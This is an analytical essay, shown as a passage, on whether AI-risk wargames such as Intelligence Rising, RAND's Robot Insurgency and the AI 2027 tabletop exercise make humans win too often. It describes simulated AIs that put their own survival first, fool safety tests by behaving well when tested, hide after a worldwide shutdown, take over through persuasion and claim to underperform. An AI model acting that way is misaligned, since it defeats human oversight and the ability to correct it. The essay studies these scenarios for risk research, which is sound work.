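Now suppose humans win 8 games out of 20, and a reader wants to know whether their real chance of winning is 10 per cent or 90 per cent. In an untuned game, each human win is nine times as likely if the real chance is 90 per cent, and each loss is nine times as likely if it is 10 per cent. The eight wins cancel eight of the twelve losses, leaving four losses that each favour 10 per cent by nine to one. Together, the results favour 10 per cent by 9⁴ to 1, or 6,561 to 1.

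If the designer half-tuned the game, the two possibilities predict win rates of 25 and 75 per cent. Each result is then only three times as likely under one possibility as under the other, so the four remaining losses give evidence of 3⁴, or 81 to 1. In a fully tuned game, both possibilities predict 50 per cent, so the record favours neither.

Odds of 81 to 1 are still strong, and a reader who knew that λ was 0.5 could get back to 6,561 to 1 by collecting more games, for example with sixteen human wins in forty. In practice the reader does not know λ, so the same win rate can have very different explanations. A human win rate of 25 per cent fits an untuned game in which humans really have a 25 per cent chance just as well as a half-tuned game in which their real chance is 10 per cent.

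| Strength of tuning (λ) | Human win rate in the game if the real chance is 10% | Evidence for 10% over 90% from 8 wins in 20 | Real chance if the game's long-run human win rate is 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 6,561 to 1 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 81 to 1 | 10% |
| 0.75 | 37% | 9 to 1 | 1% |
| 1 | 50% | 1 to 1 | Impossible: the rate would be 50% |

More games would not help anyone choose between these explanations, so the win rate alone cannot reveal the bias. A reader would need other evidence, such as the designer's notes on what changed between trial runs. Jaffe proposes restricted play, which compares how often a player wins with and without a particular ability. Testing the AI's power to copy itself this way would show how much copying matters under the game's rules, but not whether the rules are right.

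Under the formula, tuning towards an even contest helps the human side only if the AI would usually win, so the hypothesis also depends on the AI being the favourite. If humans really have a 90 per cent chance, half-tuning lowers their win rate to 75 per cent, and the exercise makes people look weaker than they are. Someone who expects people to keep control easily should therefore suspect that balanced exercises are too pessimistic.

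### Where the model breaks down

Designers don't always aim for even odds. When testers played Russell's Blood in the Fog, a game about a Crimean War battle, the British and French won about three times in five. Russell kept this deliberate "lean" and recommends the harder Russian side to more experienced players. Tabletop Games Blog explains that designers of cooperative board games such as Pandemic go further, stacking the odds against the players to make victory feel earned. An organisation that wants officials to leave worried might aim for humans to win 25 per cent of games. If it adjusted the game until it met that target, humans would win 25 per cent of the time whether their real chance was 5 per cent or 50.

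Some designers tune a game to give players a particular feeling and pay less attention to who wins. In For the People, a game about the American Civil War, Washington gets the same modest defensive bonus as any other fortress, although it was the most heavily fortified place in the western hemisphere. Gupta explains that realistic defences would make the Union player feel safe, when Union leaders did not feel safe. A single number for the strength of tuning cannot represent a choice like this.

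The model also assumes that an untuned game would give the real chance. At best it would give its designer's estimate, and even a careful designer may be wrong about AI. Many exercises also have more than two endings. For example, a war that destroys the data centres might leave people in control, but they might not call it a win.

The odds of 6,561 to 1 also depend on the twenty games being independent. Exercises in a series usually share a designer, a set of rules and often an umpire, and some players come back. Rubel describes a military organisation that gave more weight to a finding the more often it appeared in different games. Because the same senior people kept attending, an expert with an agenda could give a point artificial weight by raising it at every game. Even with a modest correlation of 0.2 between any two games' results, twenty games provide about as much information about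 the average win rate as four independent ones.

### What a tuned game can still reveal

A game can reveal real gaps in preparation, like those RAND looks for, no matter who wins. Rubel mentions a homeland security game in which a state emergency agency learned that it had to formally request federal help after a disaster rather than expect it to arrive. In another game, participants found that none of the armed services had invested enough in suppressing enemy air defences to support an early airborne assault. Both facts were true outside the game, and an umpire could have doubled or halved the enemy's strength without changing them.

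A tuned game can also produce options that nobody had considered. In their early role-plays, Avin and colleagues told players to be realistic without being too conservative. As a rule of thumb, one in ten of a player's actions should be something the player thought had only a 10 per cent chance of happening. That advice makes sense if the aim is to find neglected possibilities. People can later examine an unusual plan against a stronger AI, however the umpire ruled on it.

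Disagreements about rulings may be even more useful. Suppose the umpire decides that cutting a data centre's network connection contains the AI, and during the debrief a security engineer objects that the AI would already have left the data centre. They have found a question that the ending depended on, and other engineers can investigate it without replaying the game. This fits the advice of Weuve and colleagues to treat a wargame as a source of "issues raised, not lessons learned". But it works only if someone records the ruling and the reason for it. Weuve and colleagues warn that undocumented decisions by umpires can distort how people later understand what happened, and an umpire who spared the players early on to keep the game going may not think to write that down.

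## What do exercises without an AI player show?

An umpire can spare the human players only if the AI can attack them during the game. In two of the best-documented AI exercises, the AI has almost no way to do this because nobody plays it. In Intelligence Rising, dice decide whether the most advanced AI is safe, and in RAND's Robot Insurgency, the AI follows a script. Their designers did not have to worry that an AI player would win early, so they had less reason to weaken the AI. If people still do better in these exercises than they would in reality, the cause is probably something other than a wish to keep the sides evenly matched.

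### A race between people

The version of Intelligence Rising that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe has four teams, usually of two or three people each. Two play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions, which can be anything its members think of, and decides how to spend its capacity for AI research. Teams commit to these choices before they know what the others have chosen. They may also keep a choice secret, in which case the facilitator works out the result privately. Scores for soft power, hard power, cyber power and budget help determine whether an action succeeds.

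Research moves a team along a "technology tree", a chart showing which advances depend on earlier ones. The top of the tree is what the designers call "radically transformative AI", AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team can build it as a single agent that pursues goals or as a broad collection of AI services.

All teams share a set of loss conditions, but each has its own victory conditions. A government, for example, can win by accumulating enough soft, hard or cyber power. When a team deploys radically transformative AI, a dice roll determines whether the AI is safe. Teams can reduce the risk beforehand by researching safety technologies. If several teams deploy, each rolls separately, and a single unsafe system gives the game a bad ending.

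The game involves plenty of deception, all of it between people. Governments hack companies and bribe their researchers, and companies secretly break treaties they have signed. After players agree to an AI treaty, some facilitators privately ask each party whether it will comply. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that at least one team with significant research capacity usually defects.

The AI has no such choices. A team that develops an autonomous cyberweapon can use it against its rivals, but the rules don't give the weapon aims of its own. AI in this game therefore improves one team's chances against the others, whereas the hypothesis concerns an AI's own chances against all the teams.

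### What a die leaves out

Dice are useful here because nobody knows whether the first very advanced AI will be safe, and a roll makes the players feel that uncertainty. Rolling also means the facilitator does not have to act out a mind far more capable than any human.

A dice roll does not necessarily make the AI weak, either. Once a team rolls an unsafe result, the ending is bad, and the players get no further turns to shut the system down. Someone who thinks a hostile superhuman AI would win almost at once might find this realistic, while someone who expects a long struggle would say it makes the AI too strong.

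But a die can't plan when to act. In Intelligence Rising, the danger comes when a team deploys its system, so the players choose the decisive moment and never have to ask whether it has already passed. An AI with its own plans might act earlier, while its developers were still testing it, or it might wait until governments and armies depended on it.

A die also cannot hide anything, as an unsafe AI system might. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all new systems are unsafe, and that a safety test passes every safe system and catches 80 per cent of the unsafe ones. Of 100 systems, 50 safe ones and 10 unsafe ones pass, so a passing system has an 83 per cent chance of being safe. If the unsafe systems recognise the test and behave well during it, so that it catches only 20 per cent of them, 40 unsafe systems pass and that chance falls to 56 per cent. The developers have done the same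 research and seen the same kind of result, but have gained much less safety from it.

A die also doesn't react to what people do. Suppose four of five data centres would each resist an attack 90 per cent of the time, and the fifth only half the time. An attack on a randomly chosen centre has an 18 per cent chance of success. An opponent who finds the weak one has a 50 per cent chance, and if the players strengthen it, the opponent can look for another weakness.

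A careful designer could allow for all of this by setting worse odds, such as 56 per cent instead of 83 in the testing example. That may be the best anyone can do in an afternoon, but the odds then contain the designer's entire opinion about how well an AI would plan, hide and adapt, and playing the game would not test it.

Some features of the roll may make the AI more dangerous than it would otherwise be. Each system is rolled for separately, as if its safety were independent of the others'. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that all are safe is 64 per cent for two systems and 51 per cent for three. If the companies all relied on the same safety methods, their systems would tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance that all were safe could be as high as 80 per cent. The rule also assumes that a safe AI cannot protect people from an unsafe one, which is disputed.

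### What the facilitators saw

The evidence about the 43 games in the study comes from the memories of three facilitators, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, who also helped design the game and co-wrote the paper. The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, had not run any of the games and led the exercise in which the facilitators pooled their impressions. Each facilitator first listed answers to three questions separately, and the group then sorted the answers into clusters. The facilitators had report forms for 17 of the games to refresh their memories.

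In discussing this method's weaknesses, Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the facilitators may have pushed the stories in particular directions, both when designing the games and when running them. The facilitators also shared lessons with one another between games, so their impressions are not independent.

Cooperation rarely settled the outcome, which is the finding most relevant to the hypothesis. Hurried negotiations near the end of a game usually failed, and when they did produce an agreement, teams often broke it. Even when every team kept to an agreement to wait for verifiably safe AI, the ending typically still depended on a dice roll. The facilitators call it "unacceptable" to leave humanity's survival to dice, but their own rule required the roll. They chose the rule to represent the real difficulty that good governance does not guarantee a technical solution.

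Many of the bad endings came mostly from conflict between people, not from an AI turning on them. In quite a few games, the side that was losing the race attacked the leading side to stop it from deploying radically transformative AI. The facilitators frequently saw strong safety work fail to prevent a bad outcome because a government that was behind started a conflict. A few games included nuclear weapons. A person who heard only that "humanity lost" would not know whether an AI or a human conflict was the cause.

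No team ever delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost every game. This is striking because in at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Avin and colleagues had similarly observed that players in almost all games kept pursuing more advanced technology even after previous advances had proved risky.

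The fact that no team waited may reveal something important about how people behave in a race, but the game's format could also explain it. Teams often reached radically transformative AI on the last turn. A team that waited then would never see what it had built and, like the military players Rubel describes, had no "tomorrow" to be careful for. If that is why nobody waited, the need to finish the game made the human side look more reckless than it would be in reality, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

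The point at which a game ends can also favor the human side. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that pausing AI development before anyone had reached the final technology often prevented a catastrophe, though they call such caution "perhaps less realistic". This does not contradict the finding about delays, because stopping before you have a technology is a different decision from holding back one you already have. But if a game ends during a pause, nobody learns whether the pause would have lasted another ten years or whether the AI would have been safe once developed.

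Players often objected to a scenario in which a single company became rich enough to "capture the future". The facilitators think the players may have been right about how markets work, or may have found it hard to imagine something so unlike their experience. They mention the East India Company as an overlooked precedent. Players who resist the idea that a company could take over may well resist the idea that an AI could, and a facilitator who wants to keep their trust might be tempted to give them a more familiar story. That would be a form of playability bias, but the paper contains no example of a facilitator doing it.

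### Where the rules limit the players

The designers let the human players invent their own policies, share safety research, sign treaties or refuse to build the most advanced technology. In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety. The facilitators suspect that some of these teams were expressing the players' own views and that others were just trying to gain soft power. If real leaders care less about safety than the people who attend such events, the game's outcomes are too optimistic, but this bias comes from who attended rather than from the rules.

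Other rules make control difficult. A US team that wants to nationalise an AI company may first have to overcome opposition in Congress or a legal challenge, and the facilitator adds a check for each. Elections can replace the president halfway through a long-term strategy. The facilitator can also decide that someone else has made a research breakthrough independently, so a team cannot always stop a technology from appearing by keeping its own work secret. These rules reduce player agency for the sake of realism.

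Some of the game's pessimism also comes directly from its design. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that they built it so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early. They also sped up the arrival of advanced AI, which leaves governments even less time. They report that companies outpaced governments in most games. Global stability, which starts at seven out of ten, typically fell to two or three by the fourth turn. The players could have prevented some of this, so their failure to do so is informative, but the result is not independent evidence that real governments will be too slow.

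### The missing win rate

The findings from the 43 games do not include a human win rate. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe events as happening "often" or "in quite a few games", and say a handful of games gave them grounds for optimism. Readers cannot tell from this how many games ended well, how many ended in war, or how often an unsafe roll was to blame.

The 17 report forms would not be enough to establish how often the games ended well. If six of those 17 games had ended well, the share for all 43 could be anywhere from 14 to 74 per cent, depending on the other 26. Estimating the other outcomes from these 17 could be misleading, because facilitators chose when to fill in a form and may have been more likely to do so after a memorable game.

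Even in a complete record, the share of games that people win would depend on the designer's choice of how likely the AI is to be safe. Suppose that half of all games end in disaster before anyone deploys the most advanced AI, and that in the other half one team deploys it. If the AI has a 60 per cent chance of being safe, people win 30 per cent of all games. If the designer raises that chance to 90 per cent, they win 45 per cent, even if every player makes the same decisions. The facilitators also differed in how they decided whether an advanced AI was safe, so the odds may have varied between games for reasons unrelated to the players.

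The study therefore provides no evidence either way on whether Intelligence Rising lets people win too often. It is better evidence about the part of the problem that players act out themselves. They showed how easily a treaty can collapse when each party suspects the others, without anyone having to simulate a superhuman mind. Some caution is warranted even here, because the 2020 and 2025 papers share three authors and no other team has repeated the games.

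### An AI that follows a script

RAND's exercises make it easier to present a very strong AI, because the players do not have to beat it. Smith and colleagues ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The 50 participants across the four groups were 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only the last group consisted entirely of officials. Each group spent two hours playing the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level body that advises the US president on national security.

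The scenario was set 12 to 18 months in the future. Participants were to assume that technology, politics and computer vulnerabilities would be much as they were at the time of the exercise, except where the scenario specified a change. In the first turn, they dealt with an attack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, without knowing who was behind it.

The response participants wanted depended largely on whether they suspected China or an AI of launching the attack. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for example around Taiwan. If an AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the AI could spread, but they did not think the United States could both deter China and work with it.

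In the second turn, the players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack and were taking control of factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown. All four groups wanted to strike back. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area.

Many participants thought current capabilities would not be enough. They said an effective response "might be nearly impossible" if a rogue AI was responsible, because the AI had already spread so far. This is a counterexample to a broad version of the hypothesis, because RAND wanted busy, senior people to take part and stay interested, but still gave them a threat that many did not know how to defeat.

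RAND could do so because the exercise is not played through to an outcome. After the second turn, participants review the advice they gave in the first, and the session ends. Nobody rules on whether the pulse weapons work, so RAND does not need to keep victory achievable. For the same reason, "nearly impossible" is an opinion, not a human win rate close to zero. The people who gave it had just read that the AI was everywhere, and RAND had decided how far the AI had spread.

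### Whom the script helps

Some parts of the script make things easier for the human side. The most important is that a wrong guess about who attacked has no consequences. The players learn the truth after a week whatever they do, so a group that mobilised against China in the first turn would receive the same second turn as a group that telephoned Beijing. In reality, the first group might have started a war with the country whose help it was about to need. An AI that wanted to survive could try to provoke that mistake by making its attack look Chinese.

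The committee can also keep meeting and receiving reliable briefings from staff who are still at work, while hostile software spreads through the world's digital systems. Participants in one of the four sessions pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the telecommunications network, and they asked for a secure alternative. They could discuss the problem without interruption because the exercise left their own communications working. This is a fair example of a concession to playability, since a two-hour seminar would be hard to run any other way. RAND's reports do not show how much this concession changed the participants' views.

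The assumption that little else has changed probably makes the scenario harder for people, because it gives them roughly today's defences against an AI capable of a worldwide attack. If developers could build such an AI within 18 months, defenders would presumably have some better tools too. In every session, at least some participants argued that the country would need its own AI to defend itself against such attacks.

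The AI's silence could help the human players, because the AI cannot threaten anyone, offer a company a profitable deal, or tell Washington and Beijing different stories. All four groups said that cooperation with China would be vital, and an AI that could talk would have had good reason to try to prevent it. The silence could also help the AI, because players cannot negotiate with it or learn what it wants. Participants asked for a better understanding of what might motivate a rogue AI, which suggests that they felt handicapped by the lack of information.

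Smith and colleagues mention that they made small changes between runs to sharpen the discussion. Similar cycles of testing and adjustment can gradually weaken an AI in a competitive game, but these changes need not have done so, because RAND could have sharpened the discussion by making the threat worse. Smith and colleagues also plan new runs in which players may be able to identify the attacker quickly, or in which critical infrastructure is better protected. Those runs could show whether the new capabilities change the discussion, but not whether they would stop the AI, unless someone also worked out how the AI would respond.

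### RAND's other scenarios

In RAND's other published exercises, the AI is not an opponent. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs in which the AI is the prize in a race. Participants first learn that China is spending $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then an American company says it has crossed the AGI threshold and asks the government for support.

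Participants disagreed about how to respond, partly because they viewed AI risk differently. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or counter China's progress. Those who emphasised safety were willing to trade some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. The exercise can show this disagreement but not who was right, because the AI never does anything.

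In the Viral Uplift exercises that Shenk and colleagues describe, AI is a tool that people misuse. They have used it to help create a virus, which escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants debated, among other things, whether AI adds to existing biological threats or changes them completely. They gave the highest priority to better outbreak surveillance, which would be useful however capable the AI was.

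*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) covers three sessions that used the same method in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional model from a government-funded company, to carry out cyberattacks. The ministers can pressure the company in the first turn, but they lose that leverage in the second, when another developer releases an equally capable model with few safeguards that anyone can download and run.

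In this second turn, halfway through the exercise, the scenario's designers deliberately took away the players' best option, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that designers always protect player agency. They could do this without spoiling the session because they wanted officials to discover what they lacked. The officials found that they had no agreed threshold for calling something a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing when they could have been responding.

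The reports on Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots, Viral Uplift and the European sessions describe 23 runs in total. The AI acts on its own only in the four runs of Robot Insurgency. RAND may have held other exercises like it among its hundreds of simulations, but that total is not evidence that hundreds of groups have tried to stop a rogue AI.

### Why more runs would not measure AI advantage

The exercises test whether officials can agree on a plan and whether they know which capabilities it would require. Both are useful to learn. Girven, a co-author of the Viral Uplift report, wrote in the RAND centre's newsletter that the exercises are "testing whether society can maintain control" as machines begin to act faster. That claims too much, because nobody gains or loses control as a result of what the players do, and it is further from what the RAND reports set out to study.

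A direct test of AI advantage would compare how often people lost to a weaker and a stronger AI in the same scenario. In Intelligence Rising, a designer could represent the stronger AI by making an unsafe roll more likely. Apart from any change in players' willingness to deploy the AI, the designer could calculate beforehand how much more often people would lose. In Robot Insurgency, RAND could write a second turn in which the AI had spread twice as far. This might make the participants gloomier, but the exercise would still produce no result to compare.

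RAND intends to combine its scenarios and look for recommendations that recur. Smith and colleagues hope that running a single scenario enough times will eventually make it possible to judge which policies are best. Repetition can show that an idea occurs to many different people, which may be a good reason to examine it. All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted a way to shut down selected machines without shutting down everything. If forty more groups wanted the same thing, RAND would know that the demand was widespread, but not whether the AI would allow such a shutdown.

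## What happens when a person plays the AI?

In the AI Futures Project's exercise, one of the participants plays the AI, so the AI can try to resist a shutdown. That person can lie, make deals, copy the AI to other computers or wait for a better moment to act. This makes the exercise more like a contest between people and an AI than Intelligence Rising or RAND's discussions are. It also brings back the risk that the AI will win early, which gives designers a reason to weaken it.

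### How the exercise works

Each participant has a role with some influence over AI. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, described one run in June 2025 in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*. Adler played the AI, others played the US president and chief of staff, and one person represented everyone who works on AI safety. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an announcement for a local session from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, lists other roles, including China, the press and public, and both the leadership and the safety team of the leading AI company.

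The AI Futures Project starts the game in April 2027 because it considers this the last point at which its scenario is close to a robust prediction. It doubts any government would intervene in a major way before someone builds an automated research engineer, but expects governments to consider extreme moves afterwards. The Montréal version starts in January 2028, when a US company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee. Both starting points make the game harder for the human players, because the race has already started and they cannot go back to prepare for it.

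The AI player begins by rolling dice to determine what the AI values. Adler rolled an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity. Other rolls can produce an aligned AI, one that wants what its developers intended, or an AI with a mixture of good and bad goals. This roll comes at the start, unlike the one in Intelligence Rising, and a person then spends hours deciding how an AI with those goals would behave. The odds of each result still affect how often people win.

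A round takes about 30 minutes and represents a few months, or one to three months in the Montréal version. Players may attempt whatever their characters could plausibly do. The facilitator, whom the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance calls "Reality", plays the rest of the world, rules on contested actions and rolls dice when the result is uncertain. Organisers can change the pace. For a session in Munich, they planned ten-minute turns, each representing one month.

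The AI becomes more capable each round, including at training its successors, on the schedule forecast in *AI 2027*. Setting the schedule in advance partly protects against playability bias, because a facilitator who sees the humans losing cannot quietly slow the AI's progress. But the forecast is very uncertain. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected AI to go during 2027 from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. They thought this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

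With two-month turns, the human players get six turns under the central forecast before AI surpasses humans at everything. They would get about one turn at the fastest pace and thirty turns, or fifteen hours of play, at the slowest. The central forecast suits an afternoon's game much better than either extreme. The project published it as a best guess about the world, so there is no reason to think anyone chose it for convenience. But games played only at that pace leave out futures in which people would have almost no time to respond, or would have years.

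AI players can also depart from the schedule. In one of the project's exercises, every AI was misaligned, and all of them essentially refused to improve themselves rapidly because they doubted they could control the resulting superintelligences. This may have given the humans more time, although neither the designer nor the umpire had acted to help them.

### A forecast partly built from games

Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than a hundred people when they wrote *AI 2027*. The exercise now takes its pace and opening situation from the scenario. A new game that unfolds much like *AI 2027* is therefore weak evidence that the forecast is right, because the game is based partly on a forecast that earlier games helped to shape.

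The need for a winnable ending does not seem to have shaped the scenario itself. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it one period at a time and say they were not aiming for any particular ending. Their first ending was disastrous, and they then needed several attempts to write a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises. But a written scenario does not have to keep a dozen players occupied until the end, so their willingness to end it badly is weak evidence of how they run a game.

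### One easy win for each side

Thomas Kwa took part in two runs of the exercise, with opposite results. In the first, the US government was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the participants expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible. The pause succeeded, so the humans won easily.

In the second run, called "Optimal China", China was the worried and competent actor instead, and this time the AIs won easily. China regarded both human extinction and American dominance through AI as unacceptable, while the AI companies, Europe and the safety community behaved roughly as participants expected them to in reality.

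Kwa attributes the difference mostly to bargaining power. If the United States proposes a pause and China refuses, the United States can go back to a race it is likely to win, at some risk of an AI takeover. China therefore has good reason to accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. But when China proposes the pause, it has little to offer an American government that is ahead and does not worry about a takeover. Even economic partners such as Brazil would not support China's proposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

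The AIs in "Optimal China" won largely by persuasion. Once AI advice became good enough, everyone with power needed an AI adviser, and the AIs used each conflict between people to advance their own goals. Kwa concluded that an AI could effectively take over this way early in the game, before it became superhumanly persuasive. He is not sure, though, that real AIs will be as persuasive as those in the exercises. Even an AI that followed its developers' written rules could become dangerous, because people under its influence might rewrite the rules to suit it.

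The AI in this run wanted power but had some ethical limits. Safety tests at the American companies missed its desire for power because they mainly checked for flagrant misconduct, which this AI would not have committed anyway. The tests worked as their makers intended but gave them false confidence. A die roll cannot easily represent this kind of failure, which happened because the AI player had goals that the tests did not cover.

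The AIs won even though the designers had not joined them into a single mind. AIs with different instructions often came into conflict. At the start, about a fifth of all AIs ran in the leading company's data centres under much the same instructions, and at one point the share was a little over half. The five largest groups controlled roughly 90 per cent of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. The AIs also won despite missile strikes on data centres that destroyed much of the world's computing power.

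An AI can also win by persuasion without ending the game early. Once everyone trusts its advice, the president can keep holding meetings and signing orders without knowing that the AI now makes the important decisions. A game can therefore keep its players busy to the end without giving them a real chance of winning. This weakens one of the main reasons to expect playability bias, at least in games where the AI prefers to stay hidden.

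### How much the starting assumptions decided

The contrast between Kwa's two games is weak evidence, because he played each version only once and the AI may have had different goals in each. If humans had an even chance in both versions, a human win followed by an AI win would still happen a quarter of the time. The bargaining argument is stronger evidence, because it gives a reason to expect the same thing to happen again.

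Even so, a different team playing China might have done better. Daniel Kokotajlo thought China could have been bolder and pressed for a deal early on, and he wanted to see someone try again. China had little time to do this, since the scenario began only about nine months before superintelligence. At one to three months per turn, that is roughly three to nine turns.

The organisers' choice of governments can greatly change how often humans win, even if the AI stays the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people win 90 per cent of games in which a cautious US government leads a pause and 10 per cent of all others. People will win 50 per cent of games overall if organisers use the cautious government in half of them, but 18 per cent if they use it in one out of ten.

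Applying such results to the real world requires an estimate of how likely a cautious US government is. The first of Kwa's games resembled *AI 2040*, the plan in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the plan's individual authors give it only a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening. With the invented win rates above, those figures would imply an overall human win rate of 12 to 22 per cent.

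Friedman objects that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy cannot assume the political change the policy depends on. He is right if the question is whether people will avoid a disaster. But an exercise may fairly assume a cautious president to find out what such a president could achieve. The restored fleet in Millennium Challenge was a similar assumption. The AI Futures Project states its assumption openly, which makes the result much easier to interpret.

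A pause that counts as a win may not last. Friedman reports that the plan's own analysis gives the agreement roughly a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the pause in Kwa's first game was equally fragile, nearly half of such pauses would break down or be badly weakened within a decade. Some would recover, and a damaged agreement is not an AI takeover, but an exercise that ends during the pause counts all of them as wins.

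None of this is strictly playability bias. The organisers made the US government cautious in order to explore a policy, and nothing suggests that they did it to make the game more enjoyable for the human players. "Optimal China" also made things easier for the humans by giving them one government that was more careful than the participants expected, but the humans still lost.

### The shutdown that came too late

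Another run, held in Washington, included prominent AI thinkers and people with senior government experience. When the AI openly turned against its developers, the players had an unmistakable warning, and they unplugged the servers worldwide. Many people hope governments would do the same if an AI went rogue.

It took them a few months to finish the job. By then, a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers they had not found. At the end of the game, the players concluded that they had lost. They largely agreed that the AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else and find some way to rebuild its power, perhaps by hacking, by manipulating people or by a method that had not occurred to them.

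However, the players forecast the defeat rather than playing it out. They had played only through a successful shutdown and an incomplete search. If the game had ended on the day the servers were shut down, the result would have been a human victory. At the end of the final turn, the fairest result to record might have been "undecided".

In their discussion, the players considered what would happen after the game ended, which corrected for the way a fixed finishing time can favour people. But they also counted a probable loss as a definite one. If a group thinks a hidden AI has a 60 per cent chance of eventually taking over, and ten games end in that position, recording every one as a defeat gives ten AI victories, when the group's own estimate implies about six.

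The verdict depends on how much an AI can do with a few computers while the rest of the world's servers are off. Someone who expects it to need a large data centre to think quickly might say people had a good chance of finding it first. But the players had also shut down the AIs that might have helped them search. One participant later thought this had hurt them, and that they had acted as if they had unlimited time to build safer systems. With another turn or two, the umpire and the players would at least have had to spell out how the search and the AI's recovery would go.

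A debrief can also change how players understand a game's ending, because it reveals what the AI player was doing. In one secondhand story from the exercises, a Western AI was aligned, but the other players did not know it. Whenever the Western powers tried to get it to show its full abilities, it declared that it was deliberately underperforming. They were horrified and assumed it was hostile. After the game, the person playing the AI explained that it had been ensuring a smooth transition to a world with advanced AI. If the other players had judged the game before hearing this, they could easily have mistaken a friendly AI for one about to defeat them.

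### Where the umpire comes in

The worldwide shutdown became a defeat through discussion, whereas Kwa describes endings that grew out of events during play. Even those endings would normally depend on an umpire. Two players can agree to a treaty, but someone has to decide whether inspectors would notice a hidden data centre. The person playing the president can decide whether to trust an AI adviser, but if the same AI tries to win over a parliament or a company's staff, the umpire has to decide how they respond. An AI victory that came mostly from persuading players would be better evidence about persuasion than one that came mostly from the umpire's rulings, although the players know they are in a game.

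The umpire has little time to think about any of this. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* had played in one of the AI Futures Project's wargames, which lasted more than six hours. They wanted the simulation to respond accurately to creative strategies, but its accuracy seemed limited by the game master's time to make "quick ad-hoc calls". They felt the same about The Endgame, and thought they had learned about as much from an hour and a half of it as from the longer wargame.

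Hurried rulings could help either side. An umpire might let an ingenious AI attack succeed because checking its twelve steps would take the rest of the round, or reject it because it sounds far-fetched and nobody has time to hear the explanation. The umpire's own expectations probably matter more when there is less time to argue. A facilitator from the *AI 2027* team, such as the one who ran Adler's game, may be more willing than most people to believe that an AI's plan would work.

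Players also limit what can happen in a game. When a critic of *AI 2027* raised strategies that its scenario had left out, a member of the project agreed they were plausible but said none had come up in the wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. A strategy's absence from thirty games is therefore poor evidence that nobody would try it in reality.

Outsiders have struggled to examine how the rules affect the endings. The project invites people who want to run the exercise to fill in a form. When *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* advertised for a developer, one interested reader complained that the public summary contained "precious little mechanical information". The project hoped that millions of people would eventually play the online version, with language models taking the other roles so that no facilitator would be needed. Such a game could record every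 ending automatically. But a model would make many of the judgements that a human umpire makes now, and it could repeat the same mistakes in every game.

### No tally of endings

The AI Futures Project has not published a count of how its exercises ended, and its public description of the results uses words such as "most" and "sometimes". Most runs end with the development of superintelligence. The project says that governments sometimes let the leading company take power, and that the AI follows human intentions in some runs but not in others. Every run includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate into a third world war.

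These categories overlap, and none corresponds exactly to a win for people or for AI. For example, a misaligned AI might fail to take over, and an obedient one might help its owner seize power. The description of *Daniel Kokotajlo*, an April 2025 podcast interview, includes the question of why "so many of them end with one person taking over the world", where "them" means wargames in general. If a human win means only that people keep control of AI, a dictator with an obedient superintelligence counts as a win, though most people would not call it one.

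The definition of a human win could change the result more than any adjustment to the AI. In a hypothetical set of 30 runs, eight end in an AI takeover, ten in a takeover by one person and twelve in outcomes that nearly everyone considers good. People have won 73 per cent of these games if takeovers by one person count as human wins, and 40 per cent if they don't.

The published first-hand accounts cannot fill the gap because they are a self-selected sample. Participants may be more likely to write about a game if the ending surprised them. Suppose humans and AIs each win 20 of 40 games, and participants publish accounts of 10% of the human victories and 30% of the AI victories. Readers will find two human victories and six AI victories, and may conclude that humans win only a quarter of the time. If participants preferred to share hopeful endings, readers might instead overestimate how often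 humans win. Confidentiality also limits what the accounts can include. Kwa, for instance, played under a rule that kept him from naming his role or the other players.

Even a self-selected sample can disprove the claim that designers always weaken the AI enough for people to win. If they did, the AIs could not have won easily in "Optimal China", and the players in Washington would not have judged themselves beaten after shutting down the world's servers. These results do not rule out a smaller bias. Designers who expected AIs to win nine games out of ten from a given starting point might have built an exercise in which the AIs win only six. A participant who saw one of those six wins would have no way to notice the bias.

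## Can people play or judge an opponent smarter than themselves?

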